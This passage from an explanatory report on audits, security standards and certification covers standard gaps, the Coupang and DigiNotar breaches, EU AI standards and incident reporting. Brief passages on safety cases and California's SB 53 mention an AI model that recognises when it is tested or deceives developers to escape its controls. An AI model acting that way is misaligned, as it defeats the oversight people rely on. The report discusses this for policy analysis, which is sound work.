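The ordinary program may be the most useful of these. It will report that two numbers differ regardless of what anyone argues, and anyone can run it again. It will miss whatever its programmer didn't anticipate, so people still have to examine the cases that need judgement. They can also test the AI auditor as the engineers in Gujarat tested the human ones, by planting known faults and counting how many it reports. If they plant the same faults for several AI auditors, they can measure r directly before paying for nine opinions.

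## Requirements that are vague, outdated or missing

Even an honest, well-paid auditor has to check a firm against a list of requirements. If the list doesn't cover a weakness, the firm can pass a careful audit and still be easy to break into. Security standards still have such gaps after decades of revision. AI standards are much newer, and there is no agreement on what to measure for some of the topics they cover.

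### Three standards taken literally

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard perfectly and did nothing more. They examined three American standards: the tax authority's Publication 1075, which protects federal tax records; the 2016 version of PCI DSS, which protects payment card data; and CIP 007-6, one of the security rules for the electricity grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line and logged anything that could leave a compliant organisation insecure. They dropped findings they couldn't all agree on and graded the remaining 148 problems by likelihood and severity.

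They then asked four experts to judge 49 of these problems, including 25 of the 28 most serious. Two experts worked for New York City's cyber command, one worked for a member of the PCI council, and one had helped write the grid rules. Experts "confirmed" a problem if they had seen it, or its consequences, in a real organisation, and called it "plausible" if it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | High or extremely high risk | Moderate | Low | Experts confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
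|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication 1075 (tax) | 309 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS (cards) | 851 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP 007-6 (grid) | 79 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The 36 confirmed problems are mostly evidence about the tax and card standards, which account for 35 of them. The grid expert confirmed only one of the nine he saw. He may have been lenient towards rules he had helped to write, but he also pointed out that other documents in the same set fill some of the gaps in CIP 007-6, which the researchers had read on its own.

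Many of the problems were missing details. The card standard told firms to fix the weaknesses penetration testers found, but not how soon or who should do it. A firm that left a finding unrepaired for seven months, as Capita did, could have claimed to be working on it. The grid standard required operators to keep 90 days of logs, which would be little help against intruders like SK Telecom's, who stayed more than three years. It also required operators to identify everyone authorised to use a shared account. Tarn Payroll's engineers, who share an administrator password, could meet that requirement by listing their names.

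Other requirements were out of date. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, although research had found that this encourages people to write them down. Nearly half of the standard's problems were in one section, which the tax authority had copied from a catalogue of controls that NIST, the US standards agency, had since updated twice.

These findings are expert opinions about documents, and Stevens and colleagues didn't test whether the problems led to breaches. Organisations also do more than the standards require. New York's officials rejected a concern that the tax standard left the names of taxpayers' relatives unprotected, because the city encrypts whole tax records, which the standard doesn't require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. A firm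 that only wants the certificate has no reason to add them, and all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

### Certified devices with basic flaws

The machines that run factories, pipelines and power stations have their own security certificates. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 families of these products from ten manufacturers by studying the messages the devices exchanged and taking their software apart. Every family had at least one basic flaw, although 74% of the products had a security certificate. Some devices sent passwords unencrypted or had passwords built into their software. For 78%, the manufacturer didn't cryptographically sign software updates, so the device couldn't check whether an update was genuine.

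Two of the researchers worked for Forescout, which sells security products for such devices. The researchers and manufacturers never agreed about 11 to 14 of the reported weaknesses. The study also can't show whether certified products had fewer flaws than the others. But a buyer could reasonably have expected a certificate to rule out flaws this simple.

Wetzels and colleagues partly blame vague definitions for this. The main standard, IEC 62443, has four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse up to state-backed attackers. It separates the levels with phrases such as "moderate resources" and "sophisticated means". The researchers wonder where an auditor would place a talented teenager who could break into many of these devices with free software and a few weeks' work. The levels are also cumulative, so a login check that satisfied an auditor at level 1 counts towards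 level 4, and the researchers doubt that anyone rechecks it more strictly.

The evaluations also often left out functions that engineers use to reprogram a device, or networking software from another supplier. Many tests were purely functional, meaning the tester confirmed that a feature was present without trying to defeat it. Suppose an engineer's laptop asks for a password before it connects to a controller. The tester types a wrong password, is refused access, and records that authentication works. But only the laptop checks the password, and the controller executes any command it receives. An attacker can bypass the check by writing a program that sends commands directly to the controller. The tester could discover this by studying the manufacturer's private protocol, but that takes far longer than the password test.

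### Specific rules and general rules

A specific rule is easy to test but can become outdated. Suppose a standard requires multi-factor authentication, which means asking for something more than a password, and says every employee must enter a six-digit code sent by text message. Criminals have learned to take over phone numbers and to trick people into typing codes into fake login pages, but a firm that moved to a safer method, such as a physical security key, would break the rule. The 2016 card standard had a similar problem. It restricted "CGI scripts", an old way of running programs on a website, but newer kinds of application can reach card data in the same way.

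A specific rule also encourages firms to do only what it requires. Tarn's old reporting tool could still log in with just a password, because the rule applied to employees, not software.

A standard could instead require firms to authenticate users in a way that suits the risk. That rule would last for decades, and a strict assessor could use it to demand security keys. But Tarn might decide that a password suits the risk, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired could not point to any wording that forbids it. A third of the grid standard's problems involved vague terms such as "when feasible". The standard uses such terms because replacing old equipment can cost millions and interrupt the power supply. Stevens and colleagues suggest a third verdict for these cases that would record the system as insecure without punishing the operator, which is more honest than calling the system compliant.

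A standard can avoid some of this by specifying the required result and how to test it. For example, it could require that an attacker who has an employee's password and persuades the employee to read out a code still cannot log in. The assessor would then attempt that attack. The standards body could publish a list of methods that currently pass and update it every year without rewriting the standard. This works for logins because an assessor can tell whether somebody got in, but many properties of AI systems have no such simple test.

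### Europe's AI standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

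The other main standards are late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for public comment in May 2026, eight months behind schedule, and is listed for publication in January 2027. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out the same month, 15 months behind schedule, and is listed for publication at the end of May 2027. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May. The first standard took three months from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, the logging standard would be ready shortly before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, if there are no further delays.

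The two bodies have taken shortcuts to get this far. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts finishing six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft still goes out for public comment, but if the response is positive, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. They could therefore publish a standard with a loophole that a commenter had already pointed out. The standard might also leave out new research classifying attacks on AI agents, which Nannini and colleagues say arrived too late for the cybersecurity draft as it stood in early 2026.

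Outsiders also find it hard to see who makes these choices. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman says the organisation behind the complaint had earlier asked the Commission about the mix of experts on the drafting committee.

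A weak standard would do more harm here than in a voluntary scheme, because following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that a provider broke the law. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard that went out for comment, tells providers to write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but it lets them choose the limits. Tarn could decide that its recruitment tool passes if it selects women at no less than 60% of the rate for men, measure 65%, and record a pass.

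The presumption covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses, so that tool could still be unlawful in other respects. This standard addresses the provider's procedures, not the accuracy of its product. The standards on accuracy and bias will matter more to job applicants. The Commission also reviews each standard before citing it and can refuse a weak one, although refusing one would be awkward now that lawmakers have postponed the rules because the standards were late.

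Ohio has given similar legal weight to guidance that wasn't written as a pass-or-fail test. A state law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have suitable controls in place, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Choi, 2025, *NIST's Software UnStandards*).

### What assessors can measure in an AI system

Some properties of AI systems have well-established measures. For example, an assessor can test a system that sorts images into categories by running it on images with known answers and counting the mistakes. Nannini and colleagues list supporting standards, several still in draft, for measuring the performance of classifiers, computer vision and language processing. For other properties, experts disagree about the measures or have only rough substitutes.

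| Property | What an assessor can measure | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a narrow task | Errors on examples with known answers | Whether the examples resemble real use |
| Bias | Selection rates and error rates for each group | Which of these rates should be equal |
| Resistance to misuse | How many known attacks succeed | How many attacks nobody has tried |
| Human oversight | How often people overrule the system | Whether they would notice a serious mistake |
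| Dangerous abilities | Scores on test tasks | What a more skilled user could get the model to do, and whether it recognised the test |

Being able to measure bias isn't always enough to set a requirement for it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that selected exactly those 80 people would make no mistakes, but its selection rate for women would be only 60% of the rate for men. To select 40 of each, it would have to reject ten of the 50 qualified men and accept all 30 qualified women plus ten unqualified ones. Anyone writing a threshold into a standard therefore has to choose between equal selection rates and equal treatment of qualified applicants. They also have to ask who decided which applicants were qualified, since that judgement may be biased.

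Even accuracy can be misleading. Autischer and colleagues assessed a facial emotion recognition system whose accuracy is measured by how often its output matches the labels on a set of photographs. Such labels mostly record the emotion a face appears to show, so the system could score perfectly and still be wrong about what people feel.

### Management standards as a start

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids these disputes by letting the company set its own objectives and decide what to monitor. A company could therefore choose a strict or a lenient limit on errors and get the same certificate.

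That is a reasonable way to begin, because a threshold chosen today might favour the wrong measure of bias for years, whereas a company that records its tests and puts somebody in charge of them will find it easier to adopt a better measure later. Structured questions can also lead to better systems. When Autischer and colleagues first worked through their assessment catalogue, they found that their data included too little information on race and age to check for fairness. They changed the data and made the model more accurate. But they were researchers interested in the process, and a company with a customer waiting might instead have written a paragraph explaining why the data were adequate.

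The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped develop Europe's quality management standard, supports it for similar reasons. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes the way the standard turns legal duties into verifiable processes.

Critics reply that a company can follow a good process and still build a bad product. Tarn could hold every meeting, sign every form and still sell a tool that rejects the best candidates. The Commission separately objected that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's. The draft European replacement defines quality as compliance with the law, including the law's protections for health, safety and fundamental rights, but it still lets the provider set the test limits.

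A vague standard adopted as a first step can stay vague for a long time. ISO/IEC 27001 dates from 2005 and still sets no level of security that a certified firm must reach. A modest improvement would be to require certified companies to publish the limits they set for themselves and their results against them. A customer could then see that Tarn's limit was 60% and a competitor's was 90%.

### Learning from incidents

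After a breach at a certified firm, investigators usually ask which requirement the firm broke, but they should also ask whether any requirement covered the weakness. If several firms met the standard and still lost data in the same way, the standards body would know what to add.

None of the three standards that Stevens and colleagues examined had a clear channel for reporting flaws. The researchers contacted the US tax authority nine times in three months and got only automated replies. The agencies that keep public lists of software flaws said flaws in standards were outside their remit. The card industry did better, and the researchers heard that the next version of PCI DSS already included one of their changes. The grid rules would take years to revise. Stevens and colleagues want a central database of flaws in standards, so that people writing one standard can learn from mistakes in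 another.

Frequent revision forces firms to keep rebuilding systems that complied last year. The researchers suggest letting a firm that can't immediately meet a new requirement submit a plan with a deadline. Incident data also arrive only after someone has been harmed. That may be acceptable for stolen card numbers, but for the worst harms an AI system might cause, standards bodies would also have to rely on near misses and tests.

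### Safety cases

Some industries ask a company to argue that its system is safe instead of giving it a list of requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

For Tarn's recruitment tool, the main claim might be that it doesn't unfairly reject women who apply for office jobs in Britain. Tarn could support this with three narrower claims: its test applicants resemble the real ones, qualified men and women pass the test at similar rates, and recruiters catch the remaining mistakes. Each would need evidence. A reviewer could test the weakest claim, which is probably the last, by adding obviously wrong rankings to the recruiters' work and counting how many they approve. Under a checklist,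 Tarn might only have had to show that a person reviews the tool's decisions.

Safety cases suit AI because they don't depend on having an agreed measure for every property. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, describes the main arguments an AI developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted to behave well even though it could do harm. If the model could do harm, the developer needs one of the last two arguments, and evidence for trustworthiness is particularly hard to get if the model can tell when it is being tested.

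A safety case can fail in the same way as any other paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people writing it assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the job as a box-ticking exercise. A company that writes its own safety case naturally looks for evidence in its favour, so the argument is worth little unless a competent reviewer tries to refute it and has the power to reject it.

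### Assessors who look beyond the list

A simpler change would be to let assessors report dangerous weaknesses that no requirement mentions. The tester who saw the laptop reject a wrong password could then spend a day trying to reach the controller without the laptop. Tarn's auditor could report the shared password even if the rules required only a list of the people who use it.

Firms would object that they can't prepare for a requirement nobody has written down, and two assessors might reach different verdicts on the same system. More discretion also gives an assessor more room to please the client by finding nothing. A scheme could limit these problems by reserving a fixed part of every assessment, perhaps a fifth of the time, for an open search. The assessor would have to record what they tried as well as what they found. Findings outside the standard would go into the report, but the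 firm would automatically lose its certificate only if an attacker could use them to cause serious harm immediately. Assessors would also send these findings to the standard's writers, who could turn the common ones into requirements.

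## What follows a failure

A breach at a certified firm is useful evidence about the firm and its assessor if someone acts on it. Suppose a scheme has certified 1,000 firms, of which 800 are well run and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, and 200 are weak and have a 10% chance. In an average year, 16 well-run firms and 20 weak ones would be breached. An inspector would find a weak firm on a fifth of visits if they chose firms at random, but on more than half if they visited only breached firms. If the scheme expelled the weak firms it found this way and admitted no new ones, about 118 weak firms would still be certified after five years, instead of all 200 if it did nothing.

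The scheme has to re-examine every breached firm before expelling any, because expelling them all would be unfair to the 16 that had done little wrong. It should also look up who assessed the 20 weak ones. If one assessor had passed 15 of them, the scheme should re-examine that assessor's other clients next.

South Korea had done little of this by December 2025. None of the 27 breached firms had lost its ISMS-P certificate.

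### The key that Coupang didn't replace

The retailer Coupang first obtained its certificate in March 2021 and renewed it in March 2024. In the news story *3755만명 개인정보 털린 쿠팡, 보안인증 박탈되나…9일 청문*, Park (2026) counts four leaks of personal data at the company since it was first certified.

The largest began with a signing key. When a customer logs in to a site like Coupang's, a server issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the customer to the rest of the site. The server signs each token with a secret key, so anyone with the key can make a valid token for any customer without a password. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*, PIPC found that Coupang let staff read its signing keys in plain text even when their work didn't require it. One of those employees left in December 2024, and Coupang didn't replace the keys.

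From April to November 2025 the former employee used forged tokens to open pages with customers' names, addresses and orders. Coupang's systems picked up the abnormal traffic, but the company recognised the attack only after customers complained about a threatening email from the hacker.

The ISMS-P criteria require firms to revoke access as soon as an employee resigns, as the lawmaker Kim Hyunjung pointed out at a parliamentary hearing reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party*. Coupang could have closed this person's own account on the day of the resignation and still had the problem, because the key worked for anyone who had seen it, like the administrator password that Tarn's engineers share.

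PIPC put the number of people affected at about 37.55 million, including at least 4.33 million non-members whose details were in someone's delivery address list. Coupang (2025) says the former employee stored data from only about 3,000 accounts and then deleted it. Both could be true, since PIPC counts opening a record as a leak. The full number may never be known because some of the logs are gone. Ahn (2026), in *'대규모 개인정보 유출' 쿠팡, 과징금 6247억 철퇴*, quotes PIPC's chair as saying Coupang deleted access logs after the regulator ordered it to preserve them. PIPC planned a criminal complaint.

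### A certificate worth half a fine

Until September 2026, a Korean firm with an ISMS-P certificate could get up to 50% off a fine for leaking personal data. Kim said at the hearing that PIPC had halved Coupang's fines for all three earlier leaks, citing the certificate and the company's voluntary reports. Kim Se-hyun (2026) reports in *'ISMS-P 유지' KT···개보위 과징금 감경 요소 되나* that Woori Card, a credit card company, also got a reduction for being certified.

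Such a discount would make more sense if firms received it only after a check that the certified controls had been working when the breach happened. A discount may be justified because even a careful firm can be unlucky, and if certification makes leaks much rarer, firms need a reason to pay for it. But there is little evidence that it does, and when a firm leaks data three times in four years, bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation each time.

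Bang (2026), in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*, describes the rules that replaced this on 11 September 2026. A certificate can now reduce a fine by at most 30%. A firm can get up to 40% off for detecting a breach early, reporting it quickly and containing the damage, but can pay up to 30% more if it neither reports in time nor limits the harm. The maximum fine for serious or repeated leaks rose from 3% of turnover to 10%.

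Firms can also have the base amount of their fine cut by up to 40% if they invested in privacy before the breach, unless the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. They have to prove the investment with budgets, staffing records and system logs from the previous three years, according to Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경*. This could again reward good record-keeping, though three years of salary payments are harder to fake than a policy.

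### Revocation, a year later

The law already allowed a firm's certificate to be revoked for serious violations, but nobody had defined "serious" until the government set out criteria on 29 December 2025. Under the new rules, described in The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*, the certification committee will in principle revoke a certificate if a violation harms more than 10 million people, if the firm breaks the law repeatedly, or if a violation with a large social impact was intentional or grossly negligent.

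The 10 million threshold is a poor measure of how weak a firm's security is, because a company with nine million customers could leave every record open to the internet and never reach it. A better trigger, also in the rules, is a major defect found at a yearly follow-up inspection. Those inspections will now focus on causes of real breaches, such as access rights and unpatched software.

Coupang exceeded the threshold more than threefold. In February 2026 government investigators also found that its key management and separation of duties fell short of the certification criteria. The government replied that it normally asks a firm to fix such problems first, then issues an order, and only then starts revocation. In June PIPC fined the company 624.7 billion won, 423.6 billion of it for the leak and the rest for tracking people's activity on other websites without consent.

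The fine is a record, but PIPC's reasoning is puzzling. The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined Record 624.9 Billion Won* lists cooperation with the investigation and the absence of earlier breaches among the mitigating factors. But Coupang had three earlier leaks, and PIPC itself found that the company had obstructed the investigation. Critics, however, think the fine is too high. Koo (2026), in *개인정보위 과징금 절반이 쿠팡 몫…6247억 적정했나*, notes that investigators haven't confirmed any financial loss to Coupang's customers, while KT, whose customers did lose money, paid about an eighth as much.

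Coupang is suing to overturn the penalties. In November a Seoul court refused to suspend the fine for the leak while the case continues (Yoon, 2026, *Court rejects Coupang's request to suspend execution of breach-related penalty*).

Coupang's certificate was still valid at the start of December 2026. The Korea Internet & Security Agency had begun proceedings to revoke it and called Coupang to a hearing on 9 December, after which the certification committee will decide. This would be the scheme's first revocation. Coupang would have to stop displaying the mark and would lose the discount on future fines. But the certificate runs for three years from March 2024, so revocation would shorten it by only about three months.

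MLex's *South Korea sets tougher standards to revoke security, privacy certifications* (2025) reports that a firm legally required to be certified can't reapply for a year after losing its certificate, and isn't fined for being uncertified during that year. The government wants firms to use the year to improve. A less scrupulous firm could use it to avoid audits, unless the regulator keeps inspecting it.

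The April 2026 reforms may do more than revocation because the government will also review the assessors. Shin & Kim explain that it will evaluate each certification body's reliability and use the results to decide how many assessments the body gets and whether to designate it again. The reviews should include how many of each body's clients were later breached, adjusted for client size, and how many of those breaches involved a weakness the assessor should have seen.

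### How browsers dealt with DigiNotar

Browser makers have punished a failed certifier much faster. When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any website, so one bad authority endangers almost every site. To stay on the list, an authority must pass a yearly outside audit.

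PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, against a European standard for such companies. Attackers broke into its network in June 2011. On 10 July they issued themselves a certificate for Google's websites, one of at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Somebody then used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

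The security company Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach and published its findings in *Operation Black Tulip* (2011). DigiNotar's public web servers ran outdated, unpatched software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus program. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and weak password gave access to all of them. An auditor who tested the network should have found several of these basic faults.

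DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. In late August an Iranian user saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser and asked about it on a help forum. The warning appeared because DigiNotar wasn't on Chrome's built-in list of authorities allowed to certify Google's own sites. Within days the main browser makers had removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and by 20 September it was bankrupt.

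Browser makers could act this quickly because they needed nobody's permission and had no fees from DigiNotar to lose. It also helped that DigiNotar was small. Even so, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the Dutch government time to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its own websites. Browsers didn't finish removing Symantec, a much larger authority, until late 2018, more than a year after Google announced its plan, because a faster removal would have stopped too many websites from working. A regulator that wanted to withdraw the certificate of a dominant cloud or AI company would have the same difficulty.

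### Logs that anyone can check

Seven weeks passed between the issue of the false Google certificate and the forum post. Google could have spotted it within a day if authorities had been obliged to publish every certificate. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency for this purpose. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since April 2018, and Apple's Safari followed that October.

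It works in these steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to at least two public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate. A browser that finds none refuses to connect.
4. Programs called monitors read every new entry and alert the owner of a website when a certificate for it appears.

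The logs would be of little use if their operators could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, a log computes a hash of each certificate, a fixed-length code that changes completely if anything in the certificate changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until one code, the root, is left. The log signs and publishes this root. Changing or removing any old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept the earlier root could prove that the log had been altered.

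The operator can prove that a certificate is in the log by supplying only the codes needed to recompute the root, one for each level of the tree. A log of a billion certificates has about 30 levels (2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion), so with 32-byte codes the proof is under a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and it only helps if somebody checks the logs. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), Bingyu Li and colleagues tested the services that website owners use to search those logs and found that none could guarantee a complete list of a site's certificates.

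Outsiders have nevertheless caught serious errors at authorities with clean audits. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec blamed employees who had been testing its systems, and counted 23 such certificates. Google found more within minutes. Symantec searched again and reported 164 for real websites, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch, and the resulting investigation ended in Symantec's removal.

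For *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018), Deepak Kumar and colleagues wrote a program that checks certificates against the industry's rules and ran it on about 240 million of them. The share with errors had fallen from 12% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. Many of the errors were only formatting mistakes, and the researchers didn't record whether an auditor or an outsider had noticed each one first. But the rules require authorities to check samples of as little as 3% of their own certificates, and now anyone can check all of them. In *A Complete Study of P.K.I.* (2019), Nicolas Serrano, Hilda Hadan and Jean Camp examined 379 failures and found that browsers still trusted some authorities that had failed repeatedly, so making evidence public doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it.

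Browser makers have also acted against auditors. In 2016 outsiders discovered that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated kind of signature. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped trusting WoSign's new certificates and refused any further audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

It would be hard to copy all of this for security audits. Google knows which certificates it has asked for, so it recognises a false one at once. A public log of SOC 2 reports wouldn't show Tarn's customers that its engineers share a password, but it would expose reports that repeat each other. In the Delve affair, outsiders could compare hundreds of reports only because a spreadsheet had leaked.

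### Suing firms and their assessors

Under the US False Claims Act, a company that lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who reports the lie usually gets 15% to 25% of the recovery. The Justice Department has applied the law to false claims about cybersecurity, and most of these cases end in settlements without an admission of liability.

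| Company | Year | Allegation | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules in defence and space contracts | $9 million |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | 2024 | Skipped security tests on a rent-relief website that exposed applicants' data within 12 hours of its launch | $11.3 million |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | Kept an inflated security score on file | $4.6 million |
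| Illumina | 2025 | Sold gene sequencers with security weaknesses while claiming to follow recognised standards | $9.8 million |

MORSECORP, a defence contractor, rated its own cybersecurity at 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired in July 2022 calculated −142. The company left the higher score on file until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Self-assessments are rarely tested this clearly. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a scheme that replaces many of them with outside assessments.

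The Illumina case required no breach, because the government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had been hacked. This kind of liability is therefore useful for prevention, but the sums are small for large companies and the law covers only claims connected with federal money.

Assessors are harder to sue, because the people who rely on an audit usually have no contract with the auditor. After the 2013 breach at Target, two banks sued both the retailer and Trustwave, the security company they believed had assessed it. They dropped the cases within about a week. Trustwave denied that Target had outsourced data security to Trustwave.

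The long dispute over breast implants from the French company PIP shows how uncertain the outcome of a failure can be. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP hid the silicone before they came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

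Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed her claim. In France, a Toulon court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, the country's highest court sent the case back in 2018, and a Paris court found the company negligent in 2021.

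The scandal changed the rules more reliably than it compensated patients. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Authorities also re-examined the notified bodies, and some lost their powers or gave them up. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but not to make unannounced visits. Lawmakers should have copied that rule too.

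### Whether harsh penalties make firms hide breaches

Some firms hide breaches. DigiNotar did, and in 2016 Uber paid hackers who had stolen data on 57 million people, then kept the breach quiet for a year. A US jury later convicted Uber's security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed with ones that outsiders exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the exposed ones. This suggests that managers keep quiet about the worst attacks, though it could also mean that investors punish the concealment.

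Heavier fines could make this worse, depending on how likely a firm is to be caught. With the new Korean percentages at their maximum, a firm that reports promptly pays 0.6F, where F is the base fine. A firm that hides the breach pays 1.3F if caught and nothing otherwise. If the chance of being caught is p, hiding costs 1.3pF on average, which is less than 0.6F whenever p is below 46%. F cancels out, so doubling the base fine doesn't change that threshold. With no discount or surcharge, hiding would be cheaper on average unless the firm was certain to be caught.

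Firms also lose customers when they disclose a breach, which pushes them towards hiding it. In that case the size of the fine matters. A larger fine encourages firms to report a breach if the chance of outsiders discovering it is above 46%, and to hide it if the chance is lower. The objection to harsh penalties is therefore right about breaches that outsiders are unlikely to discover, and the remedy is to increase the chance of discovery or the discount for reporting.

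American aviation has gone furthest in reducing penalties for people who report their own failures. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The Justice Department also rewards self-reporting, on a smaller scale. In 2023 it gave Verizon credit in a $4.1 million False Claims Act settlement because the company had reported its own failure to meet a federal security requirement.

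### Reporting accidents with AI

Europe and California both require AI companies to report serious incidents, but define those incidents differently. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell a national authority within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, within ten if somebody died, and within two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. In practice, this requirement can't begin before the high-risk rules do, in December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary code sets similar deadlines for them, and allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model.

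California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape its controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator can learn from such a near miss before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

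Outsiders are also unlikely to discover an accident inside an AI company, so heavier fines alone could encourage silence. Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of discovery. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the ban on punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovered a cover-up would have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and job applicants.

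Regulators can investigate without waiting for a report. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and how they monitor the chatbots' effects on children. Such inquiries can lead to an order requiring outside assessments, often every two years for 20 years.

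Those assessments can also fail. Facebook was under such an order when PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that its privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that time Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC responded with a stricter order in 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty. The new order lets the agency approve and remove the assessor, who may no longer rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say.

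An insurer learns from failures because it pays for them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had falsely stated on a form that it used multi-factor authentication throughout, when it had it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation and lost its cover. Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI never receives the claims it would need to tell safe developers from careless ones.

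| Where the information comes from | Who gets it | What it can do to a certificate |
|---|---|---|
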